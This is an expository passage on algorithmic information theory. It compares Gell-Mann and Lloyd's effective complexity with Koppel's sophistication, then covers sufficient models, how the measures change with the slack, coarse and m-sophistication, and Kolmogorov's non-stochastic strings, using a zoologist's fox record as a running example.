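The philosopher James McAllister objected in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003) that a string has no unique effective complexity. If the string consists of empirical data, he argued, the value depends on the investigators' interests. If it is purely formal, the value may be close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the extra criterion used to pick out the regular part. He concluded that effective complexity is not a suitable measure of information content.

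This is correct about the verbal definition, which is the length of a compact description of the regularities. The string with 100 ones has almost equally short descriptions whose model parts range from about 15 to 484 bits, and the phrase "identified regularities" doesn't determine which one to use.

The 1996 rule partly answers the question, because it selects one ensemble. Taken literally, though, its choice can depend on the computer used. Three of the ensembles in the table have a total of about 484 bits, so the biased coin might have the lowest total by a single bit on one computer, while the ensemble that always produces x might have the lowest on another. The effective complexity would be 15 bits in the first case and 484 in the second. To avoid this, a definition has to allow totals slightly above the lowest.

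Ay and colleagues' definition without constraints does so, and McAllister's point about investigators' interests does not apply to it, because each string has exactly one value once the computer, δ and Δ are fixed. His point about formal strings still partly holds, because someone has to choose Δ, and for some strings a small change in Δ changes the value a great deal.

With constraints, the value does depend on the investigator. The two scientists who disagree about the fine-structure constant can get different numbers for the same universe without either making a mistake. The definition can be defended on the grounds that it includes C explicitly. Conditional complexity K(x|y) also changes with y, and few people would call it subjective for that reason. A universe has no single effective complexity, but EC(x|C) is as definite as the unconstrained value.

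McAllister is therefore right that a string alone does not determine the constrained value. Stating a purpose as well is enough to determine it, as the defenders argue.

Later surveys have tended to treat the describer's choice as a precondition. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, follows Lloyd and Heinz Pagels in holding that nobody can separate regularity from randomness without first choosing a coarse-graining, a map that sorts the detailed states of a system into broader classes. The regularities of x are then the class that contains x, and their complexity is the complexity of that class. A coarse-graining gives the describer more power than a constraint set does, because it determines the model directly. A constraint set only narrows the candidates, and compression then determines which one is selected. A zoologist who sorts days by the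 den in which the fox slept has already decided to treat its routes as noise. McAllister's criticism applies fully here unless there are independent grounds for the choice of map.

In *Measuring complexity*, Wiesner and Ladyman (2020) regard effective complexity and the other classic measures of its period as thought experiments. In their view, these measures helped clarify what complexity is but are not tools for measuring real systems.

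### Comparison with Koppel's definition

Like Koppel, Gell-Mann and Lloyd took the simplest model whose two-part description is nearly as short as possible. For the data part, Koppel counted the actual input D, while Gell-Mann and Lloyd counted an average over the ensemble. Their definition therefore needs a separate typicality test, which Koppel's does not.

| | Sophistication (Koppel) | Effective complexity (Gell-Mann and Lloyd, as defined by Ay and colleagues) |
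|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | A total program P, which produces x from data D | A computable ensemble E with finite, computable entropy |
| Test of fit | Length of P plus length of D is at most the shortest description plus c | x is δ-typical for E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ |
| Parameters | The slack c | The slack Δ and the tolerance δ |
| Role of the observer | Chooses the slack | Chooses Δ and δ, and may add a constraint set C |

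Koppel's definition has no counterpart to the constraint set, which lets a describer keep a property in the model part even when compression alone would treat it as random. A describer could keep a supposed goal there in the same way. But if a property is in the model because the zoologist required it, its presence there is not evidence about the fox. In the rain example, the record gave no strong reason to prefer two hunting rates to one, and the extra 5 bits came from the zoologist's question.

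## Which models to allow: the formal theory of 2001 to 2006

Kolmogorov used finite sets as models, Koppel used total programs, and Gell-Mann and Lloyd used ensembles. If these types of model gave different amounts of structure for the same string, the zoologist would also have to choose which type to use. Gács and colleagues worked out the theory for sets and probability distributions in 2001. Vitányi extended it to functions in *Meaningful Information*, which he circulated in 2001 and published in 2006.

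### Sufficient models of three kinds

The word "sufficient" comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1922 that a statistic, which is any function of the data, should summarize all the relevant information in a sample. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. A sufficient statistic can still contain more than is needed. For normally distributed measurements with a known spread, the averages of the even-numbered and odd-numbered measurements are together sufficient, but the overall average is enough, so it is the minimal sufficient statistic.

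Fisher's notion of sufficiency concerns averages over all possible samples, whereas Gács and colleagues wanted a relation between one string and one model. They proved that a function of the data is sufficient in Fisher's sense exactly when, with high probability, it meets a version of the algorithmic condition.

In the algorithmic theory, a model is sufficient for x if its model part and data part add up to K(x), up to a constant:

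- for a finite set S, K(S) + log|S| = K(x)
- for a computable distribution P, K(P) + log 1/P(x) = K(x)
- for a total function f, K(f) + l(d) = K(x), where d is the shortest input for which f(d) = x, and l(d) is its length.

In each class, the minimal sufficient model is the sufficient model with the shortest description. Vitányi defines the sophistication of x as K(f) for the minimal sufficient function f. This is close to Koppel's definition, but it allows a constant slack and drops the rule about prefixes. The sufficiency condition for distributions uses the probability of x itself instead of the entropy that Gell-Mann and Lloyd used, so it needs no separate typicality test.

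Gács and colleagues proved that a set is sufficient exactly when x is typical of it and the set can be computed from the shortest program for x with only a constant number of extra bits. To adapt one of their examples to the fox, suppose it rains in a random half of 1,000 intervals, and the fox hunts in a random half of the rainy ones and never in the dry ones. The record is typical of the set of all records with no hunting in dry intervals, and its index in that set takes 500 bits. But describing the set means describing the weather, which takes another 1,000 bits, so the total is 1,500. A model that gives only the rate of hunting, one quarter, needs about 811 bits in total. The other 689 bits are information about the rain that nobody could recover from the fox's record. A sufficient model leaves out such information, even when it concerns the true cause of the behavior.

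Vitányi also proved that no string has more than a fixed number of sufficient models, which is the same for all strings. The string with 100 ones is consistent with this limit, even though it has good models of almost every length between 20 and 484 bits. Most of those models need extra bits to specify how much of the string they fix. These can amount to about log n bits, so a constant slack excludes most of the models when the string is long.

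### Why a model must always halt

Koppel allowed only total programs as models. Without this restriction, sophistication would be zero for every string, up to a constant. Vitányi's proof is short:

1. Take the best two-part description of x, with model f and data d.
2. A universal computer U can run any program on any data, so it produces x from the pair (f, d).
3. Now treat U as the model and the whole pair as its data. The description of U has a fixed length, which does not depend on x.
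4. The new data part is about as long as f and d together, which is K(x). The total is therefore still K(x) up to a constant, and U is a sufficient model of x.

For the 1,000-bit string of doubled bits, this moves the 60-bit doubling program into the data part, which grows from 500 to 560 bits. As an explanation, U amounts to the claim that some program produced the record, which is true of every record.

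Totality excludes U, because some of its inputs are programs that never halt. No total function can replace it, by a standard diagonal argument. Suppose a total function g could imitate all the others, so that g(i, d) is the output of the i-th total function on input d. The function that maps i to g(i, i) with a 1 appended is also total, but for every i it differs from the i-th function on input i, so g does not imitate it.

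Gács and colleagues found a similar collapse for sets. For any k, a program can list all strings of complexity at most k by running every program of up to k bits and printing the outputs, but there is no way to tell when the list is complete. If such a program counts as a description, describing the set takes only as many bits as describing k, and the set is the minimal sufficient model of every string x with complexity k. The model then contains no information about x except K(x). The first n digits of π would have the same model as most strings only about log n bits long.

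If the program must halt after listing the last member, this set takes about k bits to describe. This is because anyone with the complete list could find the first string that is not on it, and that string has a complexity above k. The index takes nearly k more bits, so the two-part description is almost twice as long as K(x).

Requiring models to be total still allows a universal program with a time limit. A program that runs its input for at most 2^(2^n) steps, where n is the length of the input, is total and has a short description. It is a sufficient model of any string that a shortest program can produce within the limit. The doubling program is fast, so its 60 bits count as sophistication only if the time-limited universal program is longer than 60 bits. Ay and colleagues proved a related theorem for effective complexity, under a technical condition that most strings meet. If the effective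 complexity of x exceeds log n by more than a small amount, every nearly shortest program for x must run for an astronomically long time, which can exceed even a tower of exponents whose height is roughly K(x).

### How far the three classes agree

Vitányi showed how to translate a sufficient model from one class into another. A set becomes a distribution by giving each member the same probability. A distribution P becomes a function through the Shannon–Fano code, which gives each string y a codeword of about log 1/P(y) bits. The function decodes the codewords, and the data part is the codeword of x. Both steps preserve the lengths of the two parts up to a constant.

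A function can be converted to a set as Koppel's programs were, by collecting its outputs for all inputs no longer than d. The description of the set must include l(d), which can take slightly more than log n bits. Vitányi concludes that the amount of meaningful information in a string differs by at most a logarithmic term between the three classes. The amount therefore falls to zero abruptly, when the class admits a universal model, rather than gradually as the class widens.

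A logarithmic term can still be large compared with the structure of a simple string. The table gives a good model of each kind for the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, again ignoring overhead.

| Kind of model | Model | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set | All 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones | 20 | 464 |
| Distribution | 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands on one a tenth of the time | 15 | 469 |
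| Total function | Read a length, a number of ones and an index, and print the string with that index | A constant | 484 |

The function reads the numbers 1,000 and 100 from its data, whereas a set or a distribution must include such numbers in the model. The theorem allows this 20-bit difference, but the difference is the whole of the model. We can therefore infer little from the agreement between the classes about agents whose habits take only a few times log n bits to describe. The example also weakens Grassberger's objection that the sophistication of a biased coin grows without limit. If models are functions, the bits that specify the bias can go into the data part, and the model part stays the same however long the record becomes.

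Another limitation of translating functions to sets is that the new set is sufficient only if the slack can grow with log n. If a string's value changes sharply with the slack, sets and functions could give very different values at the same constant slack.

This agreement gives only limited support to the claim that the division is objective. For long strings with a lot of structure, choosing sets over functions makes little difference to the result. But the three classes don't provide independent evidence, because each contains close counterparts of the models in the others, and length is the only measure of a model in all three. The result could be the same for all three and still omit something that matters about the fox.

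The agreement also does not extend to narrower classes. Gács and colleagues consider a class that contains only the sets of n-bit strings with a given number of ones. The string that repeats 01 five hundred times has no sufficient model in this class, because counting ones does not reveal its pattern. If the string recorded an animal's hunting, a zoologist who considered only the rate of hunting would mistake the regular pattern for chance.

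Vitányi uses a distortion function to measure how far a model falls short of the data, and he describes choosing this function as selecting which aspects of the data are meaningful. People who compress sound files, for example, choose one that gives little weight to the loss of inaudible frequencies. In the theory of sophistication, the distortion is the length of the data part, so every bit has the same weight.

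### The least and most sophisticated strings

An incompressible string has a sophistication of zero, up to a constant, because the model only has to copy its input. This description takes about n bits, slightly less than K(x), because the programs counted by K must mark their own end, but the data part need not. Vitányi's equation therefore holds here only up to about log n bits.

With sets as models, the value for the same string is about log n, because describing the set of all n-bit strings requires specifying n. Gács and colleagues proved that no sufficient set can be much simpler. We can compute the size of a sufficient set S from its shortest program, whose length is K(S). Adding K(S) and log|S| gives K(x), so the program must contain at least enough information to specify K(x).

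At the other extreme, sophistication cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant, since a program that ignores its input and prints x is always a sufficient model. Some strings come close to this ceiling. The argument for sets, adapted from a proof by Gács and colleagues, runs as follows if we treat the length n as given:

1. Consider every set that some program shorter than k bits can list. Give each set S a weight of 2^(−K(S)) and divide it equally among the members. The weights of all the sets add up to at most one.
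2. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so at least one of them receives no more than 2^(−n) in total. Let x be the first such string. Any of these sets that contains x must satisfy K(S) + log|S| ≥ n, or x would have received more.
3. About k bits are enough to describe x. Of all the programs shorter than k bits that ever halt, take the one that halts last. Once it has halted, so have all the others, and one can then compute the full list of sets and find x.
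4. K(x) is therefore at most about k, but every set simpler than about k bits gives a description of at least n bits. Let k = n − g, where g is somewhat larger than the slack. Then none of these sets is sufficient.

Every sufficient set for x therefore has a complexity of nearly n, and almost the whole string belongs to the model part. Yet x is only about g bits short of being incompressible. If it were incompressible, the set of all n-bit strings would be a sufficient model and x would have almost no structure. So a difference of a few bits in K(x) can separate a string that is almost all structure from one that has almost none.

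Vitányi extends the result to functions by subtracting the number of bits needed to specify the length of the data part. For every n, some string of length n has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a million-bit string, this bound is about 29 bits less than the full length, ignoring the constant.

The table compares these bounds with the ones that Ay and colleagues proved for effective complexity, leaving out constants.

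| | Sophistication | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | K(x) | K(x) + Δ |
| Incompressible strings of n bits | 0 | At most log n, plus a term of order log log n |
| Value that some n-bit string reaches | n − log n − 2 log log n | (1 − δ)n − (1 + 2δ) log n − 2 log log n − (4 + δ)Δ − 5K(δ) |

For a million-bit string, with δ = 0 and a slack Δ of 10 bits, the last entry is about 69 bits below the full length. Ay and colleagues point out that, for large n, their complex string falls short of incompressibility by at least 4Δ bits. The theorem about incompressible strings therefore does not apply to it, and their proof relies on the same narrow margin.

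High values are rare. Suppose a computer runs all programs of up to k bits side by side and lists the strings in the order in which it finds them. Gács and colleagues write the position of x on this list in binary and compare it with the total number of strings on the list. If the two numbers share their first r digits, then a nearly minimal set for x has a complexity of about r bits plus the cost of specifying k. Only strings near the end of the list share many digits with the total. A string in the first 99.9% shares very few. The strings that share at least ten digits make up no more than about one in 512. Any computable random process also produces strings with large r only rarely, with a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−r). (The strings near the end of the list also contain a great deal of information about which programs halt.)

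### Can anyone compute it?

No program computes sophistication. Vitányi's proof resembles the one for K. If a program could compute sophistication, another could search for the first string whose sophistication exceeds n − 2 log n. The lower bound above guarantees that such a string exists. But the search program needs only enough bits to specify n, so the string would have a K of about log n, and its sophistication cannot be higher than that. The same argument works for effective complexity.

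Estimates of K only fall as shorter programs are found, but an estimate of sophistication based on them can rise or fall. A newly found shorter description lowers the limit on total length, so a simple model that seemed sufficient may no longer qualify. Vitányi's introduction lists approximation from above as a topic, but no theorem in the paper establishes it for sophistication.

Finding sufficient models is at least as hard as computing K. Suppose an oracle supplied a sufficient function f for any string x. Since f is total, one could run it on all inputs in order of length until it produced x. The length of that input plus the length of the program for f would equal K(x) up to a constant. If the oracle also supplied the small difference, one could compute K(x) exactly and use it to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

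In the other direction, K(x) almost determines sophistication. For every string x, a short program computes the sophistication from x and K(x), but the program may differ between strings, and no general method picks the right one. Vitányi cites a theorem he proved with Nikolai Vereshchagin that no single algorithm can take x and K(x) and always approximate the sophistication of an n-bit string to within n/(10 log n) bits. For a string of a million bits, that is an error of about 5,000 bits. A table of which programs halt, together with a few bits that depend on x, would be enough, but for a 1,000-bit string Vitányi's table has 2^2000 entries.

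Very little information is missing, however. Vitányi proved that, given x, about log n further bits are always enough to specify the minimal sufficient function, and that some strings require nearly that many. If the fox's log were a million bits long, a note of about 20 bits (plus a constant) would let the zoologist compute the model from the log, though no algorithm can produce the correct note for every log.

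## How much the values change when the slack changes: work of 2003 to 2011 and after

Each of these definitions includes a slack, and for many strings its size hardly matters. For the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, the simplest acceptable set has a complexity of 20 bits at any slack between a few bits and about 525 bits. At that point, the set of all 1,000-bit strings also becomes acceptable. For other strings, a small increase in the slack removes almost all of the measured structure.

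The slack can't be zero, because it has to cover the constant by which K(x) varies between computers, and the theory doesn't specify that constant's size.

With Koppel's pairs, a description can meet a slack below zero. Antunes and colleagues point out that there are 2^k strings of k bits but (k + 1)2^k pairs (P, D) whose lengths add up to k, because the boundary between P and D can fall in k + 1 places. The position of the boundary can therefore carry information. Take an incompressible string x and read its last 9 bits as a number i, which is at most 511. Let P contain the first i bits of x, and let D be the rest of x without the last 9 bits. P prints its own i bits, then D, and then i in binary, which it finds by counting the bits it contains. The pair is 9 bits shorter than x, apart from a constant for P's instructions. But P may now contain hundreds of random bits, and a definition with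 a slack this low would count them as structure. Self-delimiting programs, the kind used to define K, avoid this problem.

### Which curves are possible

How sharply sophistication can change with the slack depends on the shapes that the structure function can take. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, settled this question in 2004. They worked with the total length of the description:

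λ(k) = the least K(S) + log|S| over all finite sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

This is nearly the same as k + h(k), where h is the structure function. The two differ by at most the few bits needed to specify k, plus a constant.

Like h, λ never rises. For a string of n bits, it starts no higher than about n and comes down to K(x) by the time k reaches K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that there are no other restrictions. Every curve that meets these conditions is the curve of some n-bit string, up to an error that can shift it sideways as well as up or down. The error is at most the number of bits needed to specify n, the curve and a point on it, plus a constant. For a curve with only a few steps, this is of order log n. (Vladimir V'yugin had found in 1987 that the curve of randomness deficiencies can take any shape, but only for models much simpler than the string.)

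A curve may therefore stay level for a long way just above K(x) before it drops the last short distance. Sophistication is the point where the curve first comes within the slack of K(x), so for such a string it depends on whether the slack is larger than that distance.

### A constructed example with a million bits

The string in this example is constructed, with round numbers that make the effect easy to see. Let x have 1,000,000 bits and K(x) = 600,000. Suppose that

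- models simpler than 1,000 bits give no total below 1,000,000 bits
- the best models of 1,000 bits leave an index of 601,000 bits, for a total of 602,000
- only models of at least 500,000 bits reach a total of 600,000, with an index of 100,000 bits for the simplest of them.

The curve λ starts at 1,000,000, falls to 602,000 at k = 1,000 and to 600,000 at k = 500,000. It never rises, starts at n and ends at K(x), so the theorem guarantees that some string has this curve. A few round numbers specify the curve, so the error should be around a hundred bits plus the constant. That is small compared with the gap of 2,000 bits, unless the constant is unusually large.

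| Slack (bits) | Sophistication (bits) | Sophistication plus slack (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500,000 | 500,500 |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 501,500 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 401,000 | about 20 | about 401,020 |

Sophistication is 500,000 bits when the slack is clearly below 2,000 bits and 1,000 bits when it is just above. The larger model is 499,000 bits longer than the smaller one but shortens the index by 501,000 bits, so it reduces the total description by only 2,000 bits.

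Antunes and colleagues build unstable strings with a technique that they took from the proof of the theorem on curves. Applied to this example, and leaving out small terms, it works as follows:

1. List all strings of a million bits, and run all programs side by side.
2. Whenever a program reveals a description of x that would be too short, strike the strings it covers off the list. This applies to sets simpler than 1,000 bits with a total below 1,000,000, to sets simpler than 500,000 bits with a total below 602,000, and to single strings with K below 600,000. All these sets together have too few members to empty the list.
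3. Keep a block A of 2^601,000 strings that are still on the list. Inside A, keep a block B of 2^100,000 strings. Let x be the first string in B that is still on the list.
4. Choose a new A whenever it runs out of strings or another set simpler than 1,000 bits turns up. Do the same for B with sets simpler than 500,000 bits, and whenever A changes. At some point the last strike happens, and A, B and x never change again.

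The final A is a model of about 1,000 bits because the number of times A changed is enough to specify it. Fewer than 2^1,000 sets are simpler than 1,000 bits. The sets with totals below 602,000 strike off fewer than 2^602,000 strings, and each change of A uses up 2^601,000 of them, which allows about 2^1,000 further changes. The same count gives about 2^500,000 changes for B and 2^600,000 for x. A, B and x therefore have the complexities required for the example, and the strikes have removed every string with a better description.

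### What the smaller model misses

The two models are far from equally good explanations, even though their totals differ by only a third of one percent. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the amount by which λ exceeds K(x) at a given model complexity equals, up to terms of order log n, the smallest randomness deficiency that x can have in a model of that complexity. In the example, x therefore has a deficiency of about 2,000 bits even in the best 1,000-bit model. Fewer than one in 2^2,000 of the model's members are that atypical, so x has a regularity that chance would practically never produce, and a measure with a slack of 2,500 bits leaves it out.

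The two models also differ greatly as predictors. Suppose a predictor reads x one bit at a time, assigns probabilities to the possible values of the next bit, and loses −log p if it assigned probability p to the bit that appears. A predictor that always assigns one half loses one bit per symbol, or a million in total. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that the least total loss for a predictor of complexity k is h(k), again up to terms of order log n. The best 1,000-bit predictor of x loses about 601,000 bits, and the best 500,000-bit predictor loses about 100,000.

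This gives a reason to keep the slack small. With a slack of 10 bits, a model is acceptable if x is no more surprising under it than an event with a chance of about one in a thousand, while with a slack of 2,000 bits almost any model is acceptable. But this argument depends on how well we know the constant. If the constant is 300 bits on a given computer, a slack of 10 bits can't be interpreted this way.

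### How small a change is enough

In *Sophistication Revisited* (2003; longer version 2009), Antunes and Fortnow conjectured that small changes in the slack could change sophistication drastically. The theorem on curves confirms this when the models are sets. For infinitely many strings, sophistication falls from nearly the string's length n to a multiple of log n when the slack rises by a multiple of log n. The highly sophisticated strings of the previous section show this drop once the slack passes about g, the number of bits by which they can be compressed.

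Antunes and colleagues later proved that an increase in slack that doesn't depend on the string's length can cause a large drop in sophistication. For every large enough slack c, the sophistication of infinitely many strings falls by at least three quarters of their length when the slack rises from c to c + e log c, where e is a fixed constant. If c is 1,000, log c is about 10. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack rather than a single number. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans have since questioned whether any objective number exists.

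### Coarse sophistication

Antunes and Fortnow proposed to charge for the slack instead of choosing it, an idea that Antunes had already put forward in his thesis. The coarse sophistication of x is

csoph(x) = the least value of soph_c(x) + c over all c.

A pair (P, D) uses a slack of |P| + |D| − K(x), so the definition can also be written without c:

csoph(x) = the least 2|P| + |D| − K(x) over all pairs (P, D) that describe x, with P total.

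Each bit of the program costs twice as much as a bit of data.

For the million-bit string, the candidates are 500,000 bits of model with no slack, 1,000 bits of model with 2,000 of slack, and about 20 bits of model with about 400,020 of slack. The smallest sum, 3,000 bits, is the coarse sophistication. Only 1,000 of those bits belong to a model, and the other 2,000 are the penalty for slack. Coarse sophistication is therefore not the size of any particular model or the amount of structure in x.

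No string of n bits has a coarse sophistication much above n/2. A program that prints x needs K(x) bits and no slack, so the value is at most about K(x). A program that copies its input is very short but needs a slack of about n − K(x), so the value is also at most about n − K(x). These two bounds add up to n, so the smaller is at most n/2. Some strings come close to this limit. The theorem on curves allows strings with K(x) = n/2 for which no model of complexity below n/2 gives a two-part description shorter than n bits. For these strings, sophistication plus slack is about n/2 or more whatever slack is chosen.

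Antunes also proved that coarse sophistication is roughly equal to busy-beaver computational depth, a measure based on running time. For each program that outputs x, the number of bits by which it is longer than K(x) is added to the length of the shortest program that runs at least as long. The depth is the smallest such sum. In the example, the program that lists the 1,000-bit set and picks out x has 602,000 bits, 2,000 more than necessary, and runs about as long as a 1,000-bit program can. The sum is again 3,000.

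Strings with high coarse sophistication are very slow to compute from short descriptions. They also hold information about the halting problem. According to Antunes, x and a multiple of log n further bits are enough to decide which programs halt, up to a program length that grows with the coarse sophistication of x. In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard (2020) studied what happens when the describer already has auxiliary information. If that information helps to solve the halting problem, depth and sophistication match less closely.

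### Is one bit of slack worth one bit of model?

Coarse sophistication removes the need to choose a slack by penalizing slack with a fixed weight. Antunes and colleagues mention an objection, which they trace to Vereshchagin, that slightly changing this weight can have drastic effects.

Suppose we minimize soph_c(x) + wc, where w is the weight on the slack c. For the million-bit string x, any weight between about 0.003 and 249 selects the 1,000-bit model, so choosing w = 1 does no harm. Another constructed string, y, has a million bits and K(y) = 500,000, and no model simpler than 500,000 bits gives a total below 1,000,000. At w = 0.99, the best choice for y is the set of all million-bit strings, a model of about 20 bits. At w = 1.01, the best choice is {y}, a model of 500,000 bits. The minimum rises only from about 495,000 to 500,000. A small change in the weight can therefore select a very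 different model while barely changing the minimum, which is a problem for a zoologist who wants to learn something from the model.

A weight of one is hard to justify on principle. In a common argument for short two-part descriptions, each set S has a prior probability of 2^−K(S), and a member of S is then drawn at random. The probability of getting S and then x is 2^−(K(S) + log|S|), so the totals determine the odds between two models. For the million-bit string, the odds are 2^2,000 to one in favor of the 500,000-bit model. The total already includes the bits of that model, and coarse sophistication counts them a second time. The match with busy-beaver depth doesn't justify the weight either, because the definition of that depth uses the same weight.

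The better defense of a weight of one is the practical one that it gives a measure without parameters, so its value can't fall from 500,000 to 1,000 because someone chose a slightly different slack. That is useful for ranking strings, but it does not show that one bit of lost fit should count exactly the same as one bit of structure.

### Effective complexity and its two tolerances

Effective complexity depends on its slack Δ in much the same way. The ensemble of all n-bit strings has a total information of about n + log n, so it qualifies once K(x) + Δ reaches that total. Ay and colleagues note that any string x therefore becomes effectively simple, with a value of about log n, when Δ exceeds n + log n − K(x) plus a constant. For the million-bit string x, this threshold is about 400,020 bits plus the constant. A Δ of n plus a constant makes every n-bit string simple, regardless of its K.

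The tolerance δ can act as a second, less visible slack. Suppose δ is 0.01 and an ensemble produces one fixed string with probability 0.009 and otherwise picks evenly from the 2^601,000 members of the 1,000-bit set in the example. Its entropy is about 595,600 bits, so the typicality test accepts any string with a probability of at least about 2^−601,500. The string x passes because its probability is about 2^−601,000. The total information is about 596,600 bits, which is less than K(x), so even the smallest Δ admits this ensemble. The effective complexity of x is then about 1,000 bits instead of 500,000. For this string, the one percent tolerance amounts to about 6,000 bits, three times the gap between the two models.

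In a further paper around 2010, Ay, Müller and Szkoła followed the approach of Antunes and Fortnow and defined the coarse effective complexity of x as the least value of EC(x) + Δ over all Δ, which leaves δ as the only parameter. They applied it to stationary random processes, whose statistics do not change with time. Under fairly weak conditions, long typical outputs of such processes are effectively simple, even if no program can compute the probabilities.

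Counting blocks shows why this is plausible. A million-bit output can be cut into 100,000 blocks of 10 bits. Stating how often each of the 1,024 possible blocks occurs takes at most about 17,000 bits, less than 2 percent of the string's length. Longer strings allow longer blocks, and the share still shrinks. The counts capture more and more of the statistics of the process, so the model and the slack both become small compared with n. "Simple" here means simple for its length. If a fox kept the same habits for years, its record could still need a model of thousands of bits, but the model would be a shrinking fraction of the record.

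### Naive sophistication

In *Sophistication as randomness deficiency* (2013), Mota, Aaronson and colleagues dropped the limit on the total length. They defined the naive sophistication of x as the smallest number of bits needed to specify a set in which x is a typical element.

Naive sophistication uses the simplest set that passes this test. The set of all 1,000-bit strings passes with a complexity of about 10 bits, so the test is not too weak, even though it also admits the earlier set {x, y} of two unrelated 1,000-bit strings.

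An equation from Vereshchagin and Vitányi shows what the two versions demand. Let x\* be the shortest program for x. Up to a constant,

K(S) + log|S| − K(x) = K(S|x\*) + d(x|S).

The left side is the excess length of the two-part description. On the right, K(S|x\*) is the information in the model that is not in x, and d(x|S) is the randomness deficiency. For {x, y}, the excess is about 1,000 bits, all of it information about y. Ordinary sophistication limits the sum on the right, while naive sophistication limits only the deficiency.

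The two values nevertheless agree up to terms of order log n, provided the slack may also shift by such a term. Vereshchagin and Vitányi considered a set in which x is about as typical as the set's complexity allows, but which gives a needlessly long description of x. They proved that another set is simpler by roughly the number of wasted bits and gives a description no longer than the best at that complexity. The simplest set in which x is typical therefore gives a description with few wasted bits.

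Naive sophistication is just as unstable. For the million-bit string, it falls from about 500,000 bits when the permitted deficiency is clearly below 2,000 to about 1,000 bits just above that. Its advantage is a more direct meaning, which Mota and colleagues use to relate sophistication to lossy compression. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a picture of rain. The sender can transmit only that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. Naive sophistication is the length of the shortest such message for which the original is still a typical member of the set the receiver draws from.

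### m-sophistication and how rare unstable strings are

In *m-sophistication*, Bauwens defined a measure that lies between coarse and ordinary sophistication. One version runs all self-delimiting programs side by side and adds 2^−l to a running total whenever a program of length l halts. The total approaches Ω, the probability that a computer halts if coin tosses supply its program. Let t_k be the first time the total agrees with Ω in the first k binary digits. The m-sophistication of x with slack c is the least k for which some program at most c bits longer than K(x) has output x by time t_k. The "m" stands for a universal probability distribution, which gives high probability to strings with short programs.

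Up to logarithmic terms, m-sophistication is at least coarse sophistication and at most ordinary sophistication. (Bauwens's introduction gives the reverse order, but his abstract and proof support this one.) The measure is still unstable, since a constant change in c can lower it by nearly the length of the string. No algorithm can approximate it from above or below with any useful accuracy.

As with ordinary sophistication, high values are rare. Bauwens proved that the strings with m-sophistication above i, at zero slack, have a combined universal probability of at most 2^−(i−1). The universal distribution gives each string at least 2^−K(P) times the probability that a computable process P gives it, up to a constant factor. So the probability that a process with a 200-bit description produces a string with m-sophistication above 250 is at most 2^−49 times a constant. The m-sophistication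 of a record is hardly ever much greater than the length of its source's shortest description. A source would need a description of about 500,000 bits to have a non-negligible chance of producing the million-bit string.

If a fox is a computable process with a fairly short description, its record will almost certainly not lose half a million bits of structure because of a small change in slack, though it could lose a smaller amount. For example, a habit that takes 200 bits to state and shortens the index by 210 bits counts as structure with a slack of 5 bits but not with a slack of 15. If the habit persists, it will count as structure at both slacks in a long enough record, because it saves more bits as the record grows but still takes 200 bits to state. For the strings of doubled bits, the slack at which the doubling program stops counting as structure rises from 460 bits at a length of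 1,000 to 499,960 at a length of a million.

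## Strings on which the measures give strange answers, and the dispute over whether they can be repaired

One of the million-bit strings in the previous section needed a model of 500,000 bits. For strings built that way, the model consists almost entirely of information about which computer programs halt, and hardly anyone would call that the structure of the string. Some mathematicians have tried to change the definitions to exclude such models, while others doubt that any definition can separate structure from accident.

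### Strings that are typical of no simple set

In November 1981, at a seminar he had just started at Moscow State University, Kolmogorov proposed a definition of an object that statistics can explain. A string x is (α, β)-stochastic if it belongs to a set S whose complexity is at most α and its randomness deficiency in S is at most β. (Kolmogorov compared log|S| with K(x) instead of K(x|S), which makes little difference if S is simple.) Semenov and colleagues think nobody at the seminar knew of his earlier talks on the structure function, so nobody asked him how the two ideas were related.

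A non-stochastic string fails this test even when α and β are fairly large. It is hard to think of an example. A simple string x is typical of the set {x}, which is also simple. A string of coin tosses is almost always typical of the set of all strings of its length. If we append n zeros to n coin tosses, the result is typical of the strings whose second half is all zeros. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that examples are hard to find because a non-stochastic string must be fairly complex, but the standard way to get a complex string is a random experiment, which produces stochastic strings.

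Alexander Shen proved in 1983 that non-stochastic strings exist, using a simpler version of the argument given earlier for highly sophisticated strings. Suppose the strings are a million bits long and α and β are both 300,000. The sets with complexity at most 300,000 bits and at most 2^600,000 members are too few and too small to cover all million-bit strings, and the first string they miss has a description of about 300,000 bits. Any set within that complexity limit that contains this string must have more than 2^600,000 members, so the string's deficiency in that set is at least about 300,000 bits.

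The argument works whenever 2α + β is slightly less than n. Gács and colleagues improved this in 2001 by showing that for every k below n, some n-bit string of complexity about k has a deficiency of about n − k in every set that takes fewer than k bits to describe. The million-bit string y of the previous section, with K(y) = 500,000, is one such string. No stronger result is possible, because we can divide the n-bit strings into 2^α groups according to their first α bits. Each group takes about α bits to describe and has 2^(n−α) members, so no string in it has a deficiency much above n − α.

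Vitányi calls the most extreme strings absolutely non-stochastic. They have the highest possible sophistication, and by the definition all the information in them is meaningful.

### What the models contain

We can explain this information using the earlier list of all strings with complexity at most m, which a computer makes in the order it finds them. Let N be the number of strings on the complete list, written in binary with m digits (with leading zeros if necessary).

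The binary digits of N divide the list into blocks. If N were 13, or 1101 in binary, the blocks would contain the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. The tenth string would be in the block of four, and the first two digits, 11, would be enough to locate that block. In general, the block for the r-th digit has 2^(m−r) members. Describing it takes the first r digits of N and about 2 log m bits for the numbers m and r.

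Let m = K(x) and take the block that contains x. Its model part is about r bits long and its data part is m − r bits long, so the total exceeds K(x) only by a term of order log m. Every string therefore has a sufficient model of this form if the slack covers the logarithmic term. Vereshchagin and Shen call these blocks standard descriptions.

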